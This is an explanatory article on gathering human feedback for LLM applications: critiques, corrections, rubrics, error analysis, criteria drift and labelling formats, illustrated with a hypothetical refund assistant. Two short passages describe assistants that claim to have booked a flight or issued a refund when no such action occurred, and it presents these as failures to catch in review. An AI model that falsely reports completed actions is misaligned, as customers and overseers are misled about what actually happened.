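# Human feedback in building LLM applications: expert review, data labelling and few-shot examples

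## What human feedback is and where it enters an LLM application

In building applications with large language models (LLMs), human feedback is any judgment, comment, edit or example from a person that developers use to improve an application or measure how well it works. It ranges from a customer's thumbs-down to a physician's list of criteria for a good medical answer. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text. An LLM application uses an LLM for a particular job, such as answering a shop's customers or drafting a doctor's notes. The company that trained the model cannot know what a particular shop or clinic considers a good answer, so someone who does must provide that knowledge.

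The practice is older than LLMs. For years it mostly meant labelled datasets, which researchers made by paying people to sort examples into categories and then used to train or test models. Crowd workers supplied more than 464,000 such labels in about a month for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came next. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. According to IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, OpenAI released the first code for applying RLHF to language models in 2019 and followed with InstructGPT in early 2022, a step towards the models behind ChatGPT. These were methods for people who build models. Application teams took up feedback too once providers rented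 out finished models over the internet. O'Reilly Media's *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs*, a report by practitioners, notes that this access opened development to people who are not machine-learning specialists, and urges them to concentrate on the system around the model. Such teams read records of their application's conversations and fix what went wrong.

### The parts of an application

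Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents to find the boundary between a model and a system. They define a model as its architecture plus its parameters, the numbers set during training, also called weights. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

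In an LLM application, the other components usually include a prompt, retrieved documents and tools. The prompt is the text the model receives each time, which contains the developers' standing instructions and the user's message. Retrieved documents are passages a search step finds in the company's files and adds to the prompt. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order. Ordinary program code connects these components.

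A hypothetical online shop has a refund assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a month, and one expert reviews the assistant's work. An expert here is someone who knows the field or the users well enough to judge whether an output is good. The shop's expert is an experienced support lead. The shop rents its model. The prompt tells the assistant to follow the refund policy, a search step fetches policy pages, and tools let the assistant look up orders, issue refunds and hand customers over to a human.

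A customer writes that a kettle bought 40 days ago has stopped heating, and asks for a refund. The assistant replies that the 30-day return period is over. This is wrong because the 30 days apply to people who change their minds, while faulty goods qualify for a refund for a year. To find out what happened, the expert opens the trace, the full record of one interaction with the application (messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and final answer). The order lookup worked, but the search step fetched the page on unwanted goods instead of the page on faulty ones, and the model summarised that page accurately.

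Some failures don't show even in a trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a conversation from its outcome, which is the final state of the external systems. An assistant can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, or that it has issued a refund when no money was sent.

Feedback can change any of these parts, and much of the skill is in choosing the right one. Retraining the model would be a poor fix for the kettle answer, because the search step failed. Sometimes no AI component is at fault. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, describes a support assistant that reports an order as shipped but cannot fetch a tracking link. It recommends recording the problem anyway, because it affects the user either way.

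In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) did this tracing for an in-house assistant that serves over 30,000 staff at the chip maker NVIDIA. A router, itself an LLM, sends each question to one of seven specialised components, and a later step rephrases the question before the search. In three months users gave 495 thumbs-downs. The team traced 26 of them (5.25%) to the router, which had, for example, sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. After reading 250 cases, the team estimated the rate of rephrasing errors at about 3.2%. The repairs were confined to the faulty steps. For routing, a fine-tuned model (one whose weights further training has changed) replaced a model roughly ten times as large, reached 96% accuracy and cut the delay by 70%. Still, routing and rephrasing errors together account for fewer than one in ten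 of the thumbs-downs. Most users gave no reason, and some of those who did named the wrong cause.

The software company Databricks ran into the same obstacle when it found that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show which component needs adjusting, and it turned to written comments (InfoQ, 2025). In Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, an expert tells an assistant that its answer should work in PostgreSQL, a database system. Software must then determine which components to change and which later questions the comment applies to, in this case every question about database queries but none about drawing charts. With 32 comments, the assistant's score for meeting the expert's expectations on unseen questions rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. However, Databricks was testing its own product, and its researchers derived the comments from the same expectations they used for scoring,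 so the test covers only expectations that someone had already stated.

### One bad answer, seven kinds of feedback

*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) illustrates the basic choice of feedback with a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, give the correct answer, 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the 1. The refund expert has these options and a few others for the kettle answer.

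The quickest form of feedback is a label, a recorded human judgment on one item, such as "fail". A critique explains that judgment in writing: "The customer reported a fault, so the one-year rule applies. The assistant never saw the page on faulty goods." Developers can repair the search step from that critique alone. It also points to a failure mode, a specific, named way the application goes wrong, which in this case is treating faulty goods as unwanted ones.

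The expert can also write a correction, which edits the assistant's answer, in this case by replacing the refusal with the one-year rule and an offer of a refund. A demonstration is an example of the right output, which may be a corrected answer or one a person wrote from scratch. For an assistant with tools, it should include the right actions as well as the right words. Developers can put a demonstration in the prompt as a few-shot example, or collect many and fine-tune the model on them.

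Suppose the assistant answers the kettle question again and this time offers a refund. If the expert marks the second answer as better, the two answers and that judgement form a preference pair, which can be used as data for preference training. An original answer and its correction also form a preference pair, without further work from the expert.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output. A rubric for replies to complaints about faults might require the assistant to recognise the fault, apply the one-year rule and offer a remedy. It also covers later complaints of the same kind, and a judge (a language model that grades outputs in place of a person) can use it to grade the replies.

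The customer gave feedback before the expert saw anything. Both a thumbs-down and a reply such as "No, it's broken, I didn't change my mind" are user signals. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) divides feedback in users' replies into four negative categories and one positive category. Repeating a question or abandoning the conversation is a weaker signal.

### What each form costs and carries

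Giving feedback on a text takes at least as long as reading it. The crowd workers of 2020 took a median of 10 to 13 seconds to label a short text. The site hamel.dev suggests half an hour for 20 to 50 application outputs, or 36 to 90 seconds each.

Writing feedback usually takes much longer than choosing between outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators worked on short summaries of Reddit posts. They took 61.5 seconds on average to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. A critique therefore took about three times as long as a choice and almost as long as writing the summary oneself. In *MINT* (2023), where people commented on single turns by a model using tools, a critique took 96 seconds, so a hundred critiques would cost about $90 at average US wages.

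Explaining a judgement adds proportionally less time when the material is long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators were given a source document, a hard question and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds. Choosing it and also marking the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, took 455 seconds, or 9% more, as they had already done the reading and thinking. They gave most reasons by ticking boxes, which is faster than writing sentences. Still, reviewing a support trace with several messages and policy pages is more like this task than like judging a Reddit summary, so an expert who marks a trace as a fail should probably also write down why.

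There is no typical time for correcting an LLM's answer. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four accounting experts each edit the same 200 LLM answers. Editing time rose with the amount of new material, and its correlation with their best measure of that amount was 0.81.

Rubrics take more preparation. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had clinicians write them for notes that an AI system drafts from medical visits. Before writing criteria, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, and picked the best and worst. The team accepted a rubric only if an LLM applying it scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite in all three runs, and 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed.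 Having an LLM write the rubrics cost roughly a thousandth as much. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a medical test set. It names cost as the basic limit on expert-written rubrics.

Information can be counted in bits, one bit being the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a share *p* of outputs fails, a pass/fail label carries on average

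H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. That is 1 bit when half the outputs fail and 0.47 when one in ten does. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) puts a comparison at less than one bit and a demonstration at potentially thousands. In that project a demonstration took 4 minutes to write after 2.5 minutes of reading.

| Form | Who supplies it | Time per item | Information | Main use |
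|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail label | Expert; trained labellers for simple categories | 10–13 s for a short text, 36–90 s for an application's output | At most 1 bit | Measuring quality, checking a judge |
| Critique | Expert | 1.5–3 min; less on top of a long read | The reason for the verdict | Bug fix, prompt, judge |
| Correction | Expert | Grows with the size of the edit | The right output and the place of the error | Prompt, weights |
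| Demonstration from scratch | Expert or trained writer | 3–6.5 min | Potentially thousands of bits | Prompt, weights |
| Preference pair | Expert, labeller or user | 1–7 min | At most 1 bit | Weights, choosing between two versions |
| Rubric | Expert | Reading and comparing several outputs, then writing the criteria | Several criteria, reusable on later outputs | Judge |
| User signal | Customers | Seconds, none of them the expert's | Often 1 bit or less; more in a written reply | Finding traces to review, bug fix |

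Feedback that carries more information is not always better training data. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice the data, the mixture did clearly better, even though comparisons took about a third of the time to collect. Those quantities are far more than one support lead could produce. Critiques are harder to use, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) found no straightforward way to feed free text into preference training. CH-Wang and colleagues worked around this by having the model rewrite each disliked passage, which turned 277 annotated answers into 1,303 preference pairs. In their tests on one small model, people preferred the results to those from training on plain choices.

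For the refund assistant, time is the tighter limit. At 90 seconds each, reading all 10,000 conversations would take 250 hours a month. An expert who can spare ten hours a month could label 400 conversations, which is 4% of the traffic, or write about 200 critiques at the Reddit annotators' pace.

### Judging an answer and stating the right one

MLflow, a toolkit for recording and testing LLM applications, distinguishes feedback, which evaluates what the application produced, from expectations, which define what it should produce (*Expectation Concepts*). "Fail" is feedback on one answer. Once the developers repair the search step, the assistant will write a different answer to the kettle question, and somebody must judge that one too. "This customer is entitled to a refund" is an expectation about the question, so it stays true whatever the assistant writes. An expectation can also concern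 a single step, for instance that the page on faulty goods must be among the retrieved documents.

A reviewer can attach the correct answer to a real trace, which can then be reused as a test case for every later version, according to Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*. The answer must be updated if the shop changes its refund policy, although Databricks' *Human feedback* describes the expectation for a given input as always the same. A fixed answer can also be too narrow, because many support tasks have several good solutions, as Anthropic points out. Anthropic's example of a refund test therefore checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity and that the refund went through, and uses a rubric to grade tone and clarity.

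Either kind of record can be used to improve the application or to measure it. Shah and colleagues used their clinicians' rubrics only to measure, scoring seven versions of the note-writing system on the same 823 cases without asking a clinician to grade each new output. The median score was 83 to 84% for each of the first four versions, so three rounds of changes, including revised prompts and safety rules, had hardly moved it. The fifth version, which introduced newer underlying models, reached about 95%.

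A trace used to improve the application is a poor test of it afterwards. If the corrected kettle conversation goes into the prompt as a few-shot example, the assistant will very likely get that conversation right from then on, but this is little evidence that it will handle the next customer's broken toaster correctly. Teams therefore keep some of the expert's labelled traces out of the prompt and training. With only 400 labels a month, each trace the refund expert sets aside for measurement leaves the developers with one fewer to use as an example.

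## Expert review: finding out how the application fails

To fix an application, a team first has to find out what goes wrong, mostly by reading conversations. Practitioners call this error analysis. An expert reads a sample of traces, writes down what is wrong with each one, and sorts the notes into failure modes that the team can count. Social scientists analyse interviews in much the same way, and guides to LLM applications use their terms, calling the note-taking "open coding" and the sorting "axial coding".

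Many teams skip the reading and start from ready-made scores. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness" score while their users still struggled with basic tasks. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build LLM products. One had settled on "groundedness", which measures whether an answer agrees with the retrieved documents, because their coworkers objected to it least. The refund assistant's kettle answer would have passed a groundedness check because it agreed with the retrieved page, even though that was the wrong page.

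### Choosing the expert and the traces

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar describe the procedure in detail in their guide on hamel.dev, which is based on a course they teach. They present their advice as opinions about what works in most cases, and their numbers are practitioners' rules of thumb.

The first step is to choose the expert. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an earlier guide by Husain, recommends the one or two people whose judgment is crucial to the product, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents or a customer service director for a support chatbot. Developers often appoint themselves or their boss instead, which Husain calls "a recipe for disaster". For the refund shop, the support lead is a sound choice. The developers can save this person a lot of time by showing the conversation, order, policy page and payment record on one screen.

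Next, the developers collect a pool of about 100 varied traces. The guide on hamel.dev lists five ways of picking them, each with a blind spot. Applied to the refund assistant, they look like this:

| Method | Traces it picks | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Any of the month's 10,000 conversations | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Clustering | A few from each group of similar conversations, such as late parcels or gift returns | Failures that cut across the groups, which depend on how the software measures similarity |
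| Extreme values | The longest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | Short, smooth, wrong refusals |
| Automatic flags | Answers that a model or an existing check marks as suspicious | Any problem the check does not already recognise |
| Complaints | Conversations with a thumbs-down | Customers who believe a wrong refusal, or who receive money they are not owed |

A small random sample usually catches common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* traces misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure that affects 1% of the shop's conversations reaches 100 customers a month, yet a sample of 30 traces would miss it 74% of the time and a sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. For a failure that affects 5%, the figures are 21% and less than 1%. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with random and clustered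 samples, drawing more on flags and complaints as the team learns what to look for, and keeping some random traces in every batch.

### What the expert writes down

The expert reads at least the first 30 traces without any suggestions from a model and writes a free-form note on the first failure in each. The note covers only the first failure because early mistakes tend to cause later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, for example, it will also quote the wrong price and may refuse the refund for the wrong reason. Noting all three would count one fault three times. This rule undercounts failures that usually come late in a conversation, such as a clumsy handover to a human, so an expert with enough time can note every independent failure instead.

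Husain and Shankar also tell reviewers to describe the problem and leave its technical cause for later. They find that this produces better notes and lets the expert read more traces. Somebody still has to find the cause, and teams often struggle with this step. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One pointed out that a team can't act on a score of 4.6 out of ten if nobody knows what produced it. A note that identifies the faulty sentence at least gives the developers a place to start looking.

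Suppose a customer reports that a blender arrived with a cracked jug. The assistant apologises, offers a refund and asks the customer to post the blender back at their own expense. A poor critique of this answer would be:

> Fail. Wrong about returns and not very helpful.

A good one would be:

> This answer fails because it told the customer to pay the return postage. The jug arrived cracked, so the blender counts as faulty and the shop pays. The assistant was right to offer a refund. It could also have offered a new jug, but I would not fail the answer for that alone.

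A developer who gets the first version has to open the trace and guess what went wrong. The second version contains the rule, the statement that broke it, and the fault the expert considered decisive. A critique passes the test in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* if a new employee could understand it. Husain adds that people often write too little.

Outputs that pass need critiques too. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the customer to confirm. It passes because the customer got what they asked for, but the critique records the missing confirmation as a serious oversight. In another, a customer cannot log in, and the assistant fails because it recommends a password reset without offering sympathy or further help. Many people would reverse those two verdicts, but with the reasons written down, they can at least see what they disagree about.

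### Grouping, counting and fixing

After accumulating notes, the expert sorts them into failure modes, separating problems that need different fixes. In an example from hamel.dev, the label "login issues" could cover both an app that crashes after login and one that takes too long to log in, although these are separate stability and speed problems.

The team then counts how often each kind of failure occurs. Suppose the expert marks 40 of 100 refund traces as failures. In 14 of them the assistant treated faulty goods as unwanted ones, in nine it failed to hand an angry customer over to a human, in five it announced a refund that does not appear in the payment record, and the other 12 each have a different problem. These counts help the team decide what to fix first, but severity matters too, since five false refund announcements may do more damage than nine missed handovers. The counts are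 also poor estimates of how often each failure occurred over the whole month. If the developers added extra complaints to the pool, it contains a larger share of failures than ordinary traffic does.

Some failures need no further study. Teams often discover that the model fails to follow a preference because nobody put it in the prompt. If the refund prompt doesn't cover return postage, the developers should add a sentence about it before they consider building an automatic check. The expert then reads new traces from the revised version.

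A round of reading ends when new traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing existing ones, a point social scientists call theoretical saturation. At three minutes a trace, the full pool of 100 takes five hours, half of what the refund expert can spare in a month. More failures will turn up later. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners, who kept encountering "unknown unknowns" as soon as real people used their applications. One had adjusted prompts for two months, then settled for the accuracy reached by then.

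Husain illustrates the procedure with NurtureBoss, a company that makes an AI assistant for the apartment-rental business. The team built a simple viewer and wrote notes on dozens of conversations. An LLM drafted a list of failure modes from the notes, and the team counted how often each one occurred. Three failure modes made up more than 60% of problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. When users asked for a tour at a time such as "two weeks from now", the assistant failed 66% of the time. The team sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them, and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%.

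Nobody ran a comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of that gain came from error analysis. A better underlying model could have contributed, and complaints might have exposed the same fault just as quickly. Husain does not say how many conversations either percentage is based on. If the team measured the 95% on the tests it had used while making repairs, the figure overstates how well the assistant performs. The figure also covers only date handling. If one conversation in ten involved such a date, the overall success rate would have risen by about six points. The case better supports a more modest claim, that a few dozen conversations can be enough to expose a large failure that the developers had not yet fixed.

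### Criteria drift

Reading traces also changes the reader's idea of a good answer. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks. In EvalGen, an LLM proposes criteria and drafts several checks for each, either as program code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

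All nine participants had experience building LLM applications. The researchers gave them the outputs of a model that had read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or other named things from each tweet, and described each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks while thinking aloud. Six asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading five to ten outputs.

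The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they wanted to require only that most were. Another could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. When the researchers asked whether the finished checks matched the participants' grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own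 criteria.

This is a problem for a rubric that a team writes in advance and then freezes, because it covers only the failures that somebody imagined. The example on hamel.dev is a support assistant that passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires. The assistant would pass a rubric based on the policy, and the expert might notice how much the process frustrates customers only after reading several conversations. Reviewers who work through a checklist can also overlook whatever is missing from it. And if the expert's standard changes during the week, somebody has to recheck the early traces against the new standard. A team can still write down rules in advance if they don't depend on the outputs, such as a shop's rule that its assistant must never mention competitors.

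Drift can also make a standard worse. Adding a forgotten requirement improves the standard, but relaxing "all" to "most" may either improve it or mean that the reviewer has got used to the model's mistakes. A support lead who reads the postage error 20 times could start to see it as normal. It is therefore worth recording why a criterion changed as well as what it changed to.

The study was small and short, and its participants worked on someone else's task, so some of the drift may have come from learning what the task required. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, though forty minutes was too short to test this. They argue that participants were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw, much as courts adapt their standards to new cases.

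Lee and Kahng later built a tool based on the idea that criteria should come from observed failures. It proposes test inputs, and the user marks bad outputs and gives a short reason. The tool then uses the reasons to revise the prompt. In a controlled study with 16 people, users of the tool wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets than users of a simpler one. But the tool combined several kinds of help, so these results can't be attributed to the written reasons alone.

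### How far standards move over months

Evidence over a longer period comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and included only models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. A voter can prefer one answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. In the researchers' model, the voter rejects both when

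max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*,

where *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are the quality the voter sees in the two answers and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept. In 14 pairs of models that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among individual voters whom the researchers could follow over time. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat throughout 2024. People had become harder to please, but they still preferred the same answers.

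This resembles criteria drift, but people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so their own reviewing on the site cannot explain it. Chen and colleagues think standards rose because AI in general improved. If the shop's support lead fails more traces in June than in January, the assistant may have got worse, or the support lead may have become stricter. Slipping a few of January's traces into June's batch would help to show which happened. Asking which of two answers is better would also help, since those judgments held steady on the site.

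Experts can also contradict their earlier judgments without shifting in a consistent direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without warning them that it would reappear. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01), but individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would stand out from one person's ordinary variation. But the weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities hardly changed.

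That finding suggests that criteria drift has limits, because people who know a field well may have stable priorities even when their grades vary. But Zhang and colleagues supplied the eight qualities on which participants rated each idea, so participants had no chance to add others. A support lead probably knows before reading any outputs that correct refunds matter more than elegant phrasing, but cannot know in what new ways the assistant will get refunds wrong.

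### One deciding expert or several

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final say. Colleagues can still comment, but the developers have one standard and the team avoids long arguments over borderline answers. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge one conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

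Even a single expert can be inconsistent. Phillip Carter, who filled this role for a query-writing assistant at the software company Honeycomb, told Husain that reviewing its output showed him he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently. A bigger worry is that the expert's taste may differ from the users'. Van der Maden and colleagues report one team that missed a problem and another that saw one where the user didn't. The first team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's tone until a younger Black woman tried it and found it patronizing. In the other company's tests, an assistant did something only roughly related to the request, which the technical staff considered a bug but the user was delighted by. A support lead also has blind spots, after years of working with the refund policy and the kind of customer who complains.

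How much this matters depends on the question. One knowledgeable person can decide whether a cracked jug makes a blender faulty, because that is a matter of policy, but readers may differ on whether a refusal sounds curt. Husain tells teams that rely on a boss's judgment to check it regularly against feedback from real users, and the guide on hamel.dev says that companies working across several cultures may need more than one reviewer. The refund shop could let its support lead keep making the decisions and ask a colleague from another background to judge 20 of the same traces independently. Where they disagree, either the notes leave out a criterion or the support lead has a preference that customers may not share. Spending an hour on this seems better than setting up a permanent committee.

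The guide is more critical of outsourcing error analysis, which it calls "usually a big mistake". Outside labellers don't know the product's users, and the developers lose what they would learn from seeing failures themselves. This advice comes from experienced consultants, who offer no comparison of in-house and outside reviewers, but the reasoning fits what is known about criteria drift, because an outside firm needs written instructions that don't exist yet at this stage. The guide makes exceptions for mechanical checks, translation and hiring real experts. AnkiHub, for example, paid fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical search system. Developers without special knowledge can also catch many failures, such as a text-message bot that loses track of the conversation when people send several short messages in a row.

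### Where a model can help

A model can save the expert time before and after the first reading. Husain and Shankar let a model cluster the traces and pick a varied sample. After the expert has written notes on 30 to 50 traces, a model can propose groups for the notes and search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar leave the first reading and the final decision on the groups to the expert. A model might, for instance, file complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, and the team would then never learn that slow replies were a recurring problem.

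Their reason for the order is that early suggestions bias the reviewer, and an experiment supports this. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccination. Only some workers saw themes suggested by an LLM. The majority's choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. The suggestions saved no time. They also distorted the counts. Workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four of 200 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. A similar distortion in error analysis could lead developers to fix the wrong problem.

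The same suggestions made the model look better than it was. GPT-4's score on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Crowd workers with a ready-made list of themes may be easier to sway than a support lead who knows the refund policy well, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open how experts would behave. But they cite an earlier study of a task closer to error analysis, in which analysts who had first seen a model's list of topics drew up different lists from those who hadn't.

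Some researchers reverse the order and have models write the first notes. For *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a model wrote notes on 1,000 errors and produced 415 initial codes, while people reviewed every proposed change and did the final grouping. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a list of failure types that began with notes from five LLMs. This makes sense when there is too much material for people to read and the errors are already known. In the refund shop, though, the expert's main contribution is deciding what counts as an error. The difficulty of the text matters too. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), experts generally rated models' notes higher on easy sentences and people's notes higher on complex ones.

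The design of the review screen can bias experts' judgments. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that an AI system had filled in. Those who had to correct every entry they marked as wrong reported fewer errors, apparently to save themselves work. An expert who must write a paragraph for each failure but can pass a trace with one click has the same incentive to overlook errors. Asking for a short note on every trace, including passes, removes most of that incentive.

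## Data labelling: scales, instructions and agreement between labellers

Error analysis gives a team a list of named failure modes. To count how often one occurs, or later to test whether software can detect it, people must label many conversations by the same standard. The refund shop's support lead can do this alone, but asking a colleague to label some of the same conversations is the simplest way to find out whether anyone else can apply the standard.

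### From a failure mode to a labelling task

The refund assistant's most common failure is treating faulty goods as unwanted ones. That name is enough for the support lead, but a colleague needs a definition:

> A conversation is a Fail if the customer reports a fault and the assistant applies the 30-day rule. It is a Pass if the assistant applies the one-year rule instead, even if the reply is clumsy. It is a Skip if the customer reports no fault.

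The wording about clumsy replies stops labellers from marking a conversation as a fail for some other reason, which would inflate the count. A few borderline examples should follow, each with a verdict and a reason. For example, a customer might return a toaster because it browns too slowly. The support lead could rule that the toaster counts as unwanted unless it used to brown faster.

Labellers also need to see everything the verdict depends on, in this case the conversation, the order date and the policy page on faulty goods. Other information is better hidden. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) removed the models' names and shuffled the answers when they had 47 business experts grade six LLMs for *EuroExec*. Labellers shouldn't see each other's verdicts either, or their agreement will mean little.

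Suppose the two then disagree about a customer who writes that some new headphones "don't work with my phone". The colleague calls this a fault, while the support lead thinks the customer bought the wrong headphones. hamel.dev advises asking which part of the instructions caused the disagreement and what rule would settle the next such case. The rule might be that incompatibility counts as a fault if the product page said the headphones would work with the phone. Labellers would then need to see the product page too. The two add the rule to the instructions and relabel the earlier conversations it affects, as they would after criteria drift. If they still disagree, the support lead decides and records the reason.

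Labellers should calculate their agreement from the labels they gave before talking, because agreement after a discussion mostly reflects the discussion. To test whether the new instructions work, they need to label a fresh batch.

### Pass/fail, ratings, comparisons and rubric items

Labellers can record a judgment in several formats. Applied to the customer whose blender arrived with a cracked jug, they look like this:

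| Format | Question for the labeller | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail on one failure mode | Did the assistant wrongly ask the customer to pay the return postage? | Counting failures, checking a judge | Ignores how serious the failure is |
| 1–5 rating | How well did the assistant handle the complaint? | Gradual differences, averaged over several people | People use the points differently |
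| Pairwise choice | Which of these two replies is better? | Choosing between two versions | Both replies may be bad, or equally good |
| Rubric items | Did it recognise the fault? Did it offer a refund? | Seeing which part went wrong | Misses whatever nobody listed |

hamel.dev argues for pass/fail. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they retreat to the middle of the scale when they are unsure. A pass/fail label forces a decision and takes less time. To track gradual progress, a team can use several yes-or-no checks, such as counting how many of five expected facts an answer contains. *VideoWeaver*, a project on AI-generated video, made a similar choice. *VideoWeaver* (2026) argues that people can tell whether sound and picture are mismatched more reliably than they can say how badly. For the final comparison between systems, however, the team asked people to rank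 the videos.

Ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *DischargeBench* (2026), two physicians rated simulated conversations in which an LLM explains hospital discharge instructions to a patient. Most conversations got a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, so the physicians agreed on the general level of quality but could not reliably agree on which conversations were better.

Arnal and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of formats, because they had the same experts grade the same answers in three ways. The experts gave five ratings from 1 to 5, worked through a checklist written for the question, and ranked all six answers. The researchers measured how similarly two experts ordered the answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.34 for the rankings, 0.35 for the ratings and 0.43 for the checklists. The correlation between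 two experts' scores was 0.29 for ratings and 0.52 for checklists.

The checklists had three options ("hit", "partial" and "miss"), so their advantage probably came from asking about specific things rather than from having only two options. A yes-or-no question such as "Was this a good answer?" is still vague. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also suggests that specificity helps, since its raters agreed more consistently on criteria written for a particular case than on general ratings.

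People often disagree about which of two decent answers they prefer, even though choosing between two seems easier than judging one and avoids the problem of a shifting pass mark. Three people labelled conversations for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in LLMs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on yes-or-no labels and from −0.02 to 0.23 on pairwise choices.

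There is evidence for finer scales too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite earlier research in which people judging machine-written text were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In their own experiment, 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the panel was highly reliable on all three. But the experiment had no pass/fail condition, and averaging over 12 people hides a lot of individual noise. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

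*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Even when the correlation between individual raters is poor (*r* = 0.3), the average of 12 raters' scores has a reliability of 0.84. A team with one or two labellers gets much less benefit from averaging.

Ratings can also need fewer examples than pass/fail labels to detect a difference if labellers use the points consistently, because reducing a score to pass or fail throws information away. hamel.dev says that ratings need more examples, which is true if the extra points are mostly noise. The best number of points may also depend on the task. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), where models did the scoring, three-point scales matched human labels worst for sentiment but did better than 21-point scales for political leaning.

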